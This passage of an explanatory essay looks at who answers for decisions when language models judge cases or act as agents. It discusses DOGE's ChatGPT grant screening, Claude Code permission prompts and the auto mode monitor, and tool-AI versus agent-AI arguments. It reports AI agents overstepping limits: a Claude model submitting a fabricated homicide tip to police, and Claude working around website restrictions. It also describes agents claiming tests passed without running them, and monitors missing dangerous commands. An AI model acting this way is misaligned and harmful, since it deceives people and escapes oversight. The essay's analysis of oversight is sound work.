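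A smaller experiment separated the two changes. With fixed code in both groups, the failure rate was 35% without human approval and 20% with it. Each group had only 20 runs, so the difference is three failures and could easily be luck. A study also counted as a success if the person refused to publish it because of a flaw. This makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research from getting out, but it doesn't measure how many good studies an overcautious reviewer would block. In the same paper's mathematical model, some tasks need no approval step because general supervision of the project does more good.

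### Naming who owns the threshold

All these designs depend on a threshold that somebody chose, and if nobody is responsible for it, the people applying it may each use their own. Researchers asked health workers in several countries how likely tuberculosis would have to be before they would treat it. De Rooij and colleagues report answers of about 52% in a Rwandan study and 25% in one covering India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. When the researchers calculated the threshold from published figures on the harms of the disease and its treatment, they got about 3% and 6%.

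The health workers weren't necessarily wrong. Many of them seem to think it worse to harm a patient with an unnecessary drug than to let the disease do the harm, and a formula that counts only deaths and illness ignores this difference. But a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty, and nobody can challenge a threshold that the doctor hasn't stated.

At the benefit agency, the owner would be a manager who signs a short record of the two limits, the weight she gives each kind of mistake, and the number of claims she expects officers to review. Lonkar adds that the owner should set the acceptable error rates before seeing test results. A manager who has already paid for the software will otherwise be tempted to raise those rates until it passes.

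## What changes when a language model gives the verdict or takes the action?

The manager can sign off on a threshold because her agency's model produces a number. A language model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, produces text, so an organisation can use one to judge thousands of cases without setting a threshold, or connect it to other software and let it act.

### From predicted text to a command

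A language model also makes predictions, but it predicts which word (or piece of a word) comes next in a text. It estimates a probability for each option, then software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If an officer asks whether a claim is fraudulent, the model might give "Yes" a probability of 55% and "No" 45%. She will usually see only "Yes", just as she would if the probability had been 99%. Even if she could see the 55%, it is the probability of a word, which may not match how often such claims are fraudulent.

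A language model produces text, which does nothing by itself. The model becomes an agent when the software around it runs some of that text as commands and adds the results to the text so that the model can write the next command. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) also distinguishes a model's output from an agent's decision and an agent's action.

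Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate versions of a program that people work on side by side). The agent lists the branches on a shared server, selects some by name and writes a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

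| Step | What happens | What a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user types an instruction | How precise to be, and which commands the software may always run |
| Generated text | The model writes the delete command, and the branches are still there | Whether to interrupt, if she is watching |
| Fixed rules | The software lets through low-risk steps, such as reading a file, and anything the user has always allowed | Nothing, because she set her rules earlier |
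| Permission check | The user sees the command, or a second model checks it for her | Whether to approve it, if the software asks her |
| Execution | The server deletes the branches, and the result goes back to the model | Whether to restore them, if a copy exists |

The permission check is the last chance to prevent the deletion. The user makes a decision there only if the software asks her and she can tell what the command will do.

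Anthropic's automatic version of this check, called auto mode, uses a second language model. This model receives the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its verdict. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one blocked. If auto mode refuses three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user to decide.

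### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is an American government agency that funds museums, research and other cultural projects. In March 2025, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, arrived to cancel grants that conflicted with the president's agenda. According to *DOGE's AI tool leads to sweeping humanities cuts* (Schuessler, 2026), they gave ChatGPT short summaries of the projects from the internet instead of looking closely at the projects themselves.

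The prompt included the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT had to answer factually in under 120 characters, with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* that ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a heating and air-conditioning project.

The prompt's wording served much the same purpose as a threshold in other systems. "At all" sets a very low bar, and the prompt didn't define DEI, so ChatGPT had to supply its own meaning. The prompt also asked for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its answer in order, so unless it has worked through the case first, the explanation comes too late to affect the verdict. A reader may mistake this after-the-fact justification for the reason behind the verdict.

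A "Yes" also wasn't enough to decide whether to cancel a grant, because that decision depends on what the project is worth, how far along it is and whether the government can legally withdraw the money.

#### How much did the answers matter?

The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and other scholarly groups sued. The exhibits ACLS published include a spreadsheet in which Justin Fox, one of the two DOGE employees, collected ChatGPT's answers on 1,162 grants. They also include his "Detection List" of keywords, such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", which he used to pick out what he called the "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

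The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, so at least 238 of them weren't in that spreadsheet. According to The Verge Today's *Doge chatgpt grants canceled*, Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh eliminated 97% of the agency's grants. If both figures count the same grants, fewer than 50 survived, so a "No" from ChatGPT can't have saved many. Either nearly all its answers were "Yes", or the staff cancelled many grants despite a "No". The number of cancelled grants with each answer would show how much the answers influenced the outcome.

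Fox testified that he used ChatGPT "to highlight why [a] grant may relate to DEI". By his account, ChatGPT only informed a decision that people made. The plaintiffs say, according to the American Folklore Society, that DOGE used ChatGPT's list in place of one that NEH employees had drawn up. Those employees knew the grants, so Fox could have compared the two lists and read the projects on which they differed. He could also have reworded the question to see how many answers changed.

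The federal judge in the case, Colleen McMahon, ruled that the government had violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no lawful authority to cancel the grants, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. In a passage quoted in Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, she called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and wrote that using it "neither excuses presumptively unconstitutional conduct" nor gives the government a free hand.

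The judge's reasoning avoids the difficulty the European court faced in the SCHUFA case, where the credit bureau and the lender could each say the other was responsible. The government chose what to ask ChatGPT and cancelled the grants, so it was responsible whether ChatGPT informed the decision or effectively made it. But the ruling came after the harm, and Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* reports that the government had to withdraw its termination letters but did not have to pay the grants immediately.

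### What happens when an agent asks permission

Claude Code used to ask users to approve most commands that could do damage. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A low override rate like this can't show whether users were reading the requests.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know the study was about approvals, and approving the command had no effect. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

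| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Combining auto mode with the testers' review would have helped very little. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, about 5%. The testers mostly caught the same commands that auto mode did. They also got worse, refusing about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

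The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than programmers who are. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a 97% approval rate as evidence of careful review.

People pay more attention to an approval request when it is about what they want. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual commands. Some of the plan rejections are probably requests for changes rather than objections to something dangerous. But a programmer can more easily judge whether a plan suits her project than whether the 60th command of the afternoon will delete the wrong file.

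#### Replacing the prompt

Anthropic says it made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026 mainly because programmers were facing dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day and many were already avoiding them. By June, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

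An earlier Anthropic study also found that people hand over more control as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Learn Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) repeats the study's caution that part of the increase in sessions without manual approval may come from people gradually changing the settings to suit their preferences, since the product asks for approval by default.

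Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and auto mode missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%. On 10,000 ordinary commands, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, then out of 10,000 commands auto mode would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so only one block in six would be correct. That many wrong blocks is tolerable here because the agent can usually find another way to do the job. It would be harder to accept in a benefits system, where a claimant who is wrongly refused can't go to another agency.

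The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose auto mode may do different work.

Anthropic says that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode, and that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every command. The experiment suggests that few people stay that careful for long.

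### An action that nobody noticed

On 18 July 2026 a Claude model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact details blank and submitted the form.

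Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in October. The police say in Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that they then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached them. They called the delay unacceptable. If an investigator had received the tip, she might have spent those weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

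Anthropic said Claude seemed to be producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, and it shows how much depends on the software around a model. The tip would have been harmless fiction if it had only appeared on a screen, but it became a false report because the software let the model submit it.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms. A list of forbidden actions allows anything it omits, so auto mode treats whatever the agent chooses to do as unauthorised unless the user has approved it. A person could also have checked each form before it was submitted, but after several hundred harmless ones, she might have approved this one too.

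Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, including some US government sites. In one case, the Associated Press reports, Claude submitted forms to a government site when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". It switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works, and says its new tools blocked every case it described. But Anthropic already knew about those cases when it tested the tools, so their success doesn't show how well they will catch a new kind of mistake.

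### Who answers for the approval?

Suppose a programmer approves her 60th command of the day, and it deletes a customer database. She had the authority to refuse the command. If she couldn't tell what it would do, her situation is an example of the responsibility vacuum that Romanchuk and Bondar describe.

Often the programmer will see only a report from the agent. In one schematic example, a program treats the words "tests: pass" in an agent's output as proof that the tests passed. A language model can write those words whether or not anyone has run a test, so if the programmer relies on them, her approval adds no further check. The program should run the tests itself and show her the result.

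Her employer can't reasonably put all the blame on her. If people refuse only about 5% of dangerous commands at that point in a session, an employer whose only safeguard is a person's approval should expect about 19 out of 20 to get through. The person who connected the agent to the live database made the more important decision, and could have given the agent a copy instead.

Auto mode moves some of the responsibility to Anthropic, which wrote the default rules and chose how many dangerous commands to miss in order to avoid blocking harmless ones. Users can change some of those rules, and a company that ignores the advice to review high-stakes changes is responsible for that choice. Assigning responsibility afterwards requires good records. Darapaneni and colleagues propose an auditable chain that links the original data to each recommendation, decision, action and effect, and logs every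 handoff between agents. For the deleted database, the chain should also include who chose the permission settings, since that person may never have seen the command.

### Can AI be kept to prediction?

Some researchers would prefer to avoid these problems by building AI that advises people and never acts. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a research group that feared a powerful AI would pursue badly chosen goals had overlooked "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would choose the route and drive. He thought even very capable AI could work like Google Maps, so that people could examine its advice before acting on it.

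Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that AI tools that only give advice will lose out to agents that act on their own. Having a person approve every step slows a system down, so companies that remove that step will outcompete those that don't. If a programmer gets 200 permission requests a day and spends two minutes on each, she will spend almost seven hours on them. Acting also makes a system more capable, Branwen argues, because it can choose what to look up, try things and learn from the results, so a tool that waits for instructions would give worse advice too.

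In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, stating how uncertain it is. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

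One objection to the proposal is that a system without goals can still become part of an agent. Someone could ask it which command would most likely achieve a goal, run that command, report the result and ask again. Claude Code uses much the same loop. The proposal would therefore need controls on what people connect to the system, as well as a safe design. Competing companies may also prefer a product that completes the task. Someone also has to choose the threshold for a guardrail.

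The figures from Claude Code fit Gwern's economic argument well. Users approved nearly everything, many switched the checks off, and Anthropic then changed the default. Anthropic says that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, or proposed changes to a program. Gwern expected this kind of advantage to push people out of the process, although more changes don't necessarily make better software.

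But these figures come from one company and cover people who had already chosen to use an agent, mostly for work they can undo. They don't show that doctors or judges would hand over their decisions as readily, and they don't test Gwern's claim that acting makes a system more intelligent. The users who approved 97% of commands still turned down 39% of plans, so they gave up control over the steps more than over the aim.

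The same figures weaken Karnofsky's case for relying on a person to examine the advice. A tool whose user approves 97% of its suggestions, and misses most of the dangerous ones, isn't much safer than an agent. His example of a map works because a driver can see that the road ahead is flooded, but a programmer often has no similar way to tell that an unfamiliar command is dangerous.

The evidence is more encouraging for Bengio and his colleagues, because auto mode is a rough version of their guardrail and caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But it is still an ordinary language model, without the careful uncertainty estimates they want. When Anthropic examined the harmful commands that auto mode had let through, it found that the model had identified the danger in most of them but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it interpreted "clean up the PR"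 (a pull request) as permission to overwrite shared work. Asking the user might have corrected that mistake, but a better forecast of the harm would not have.
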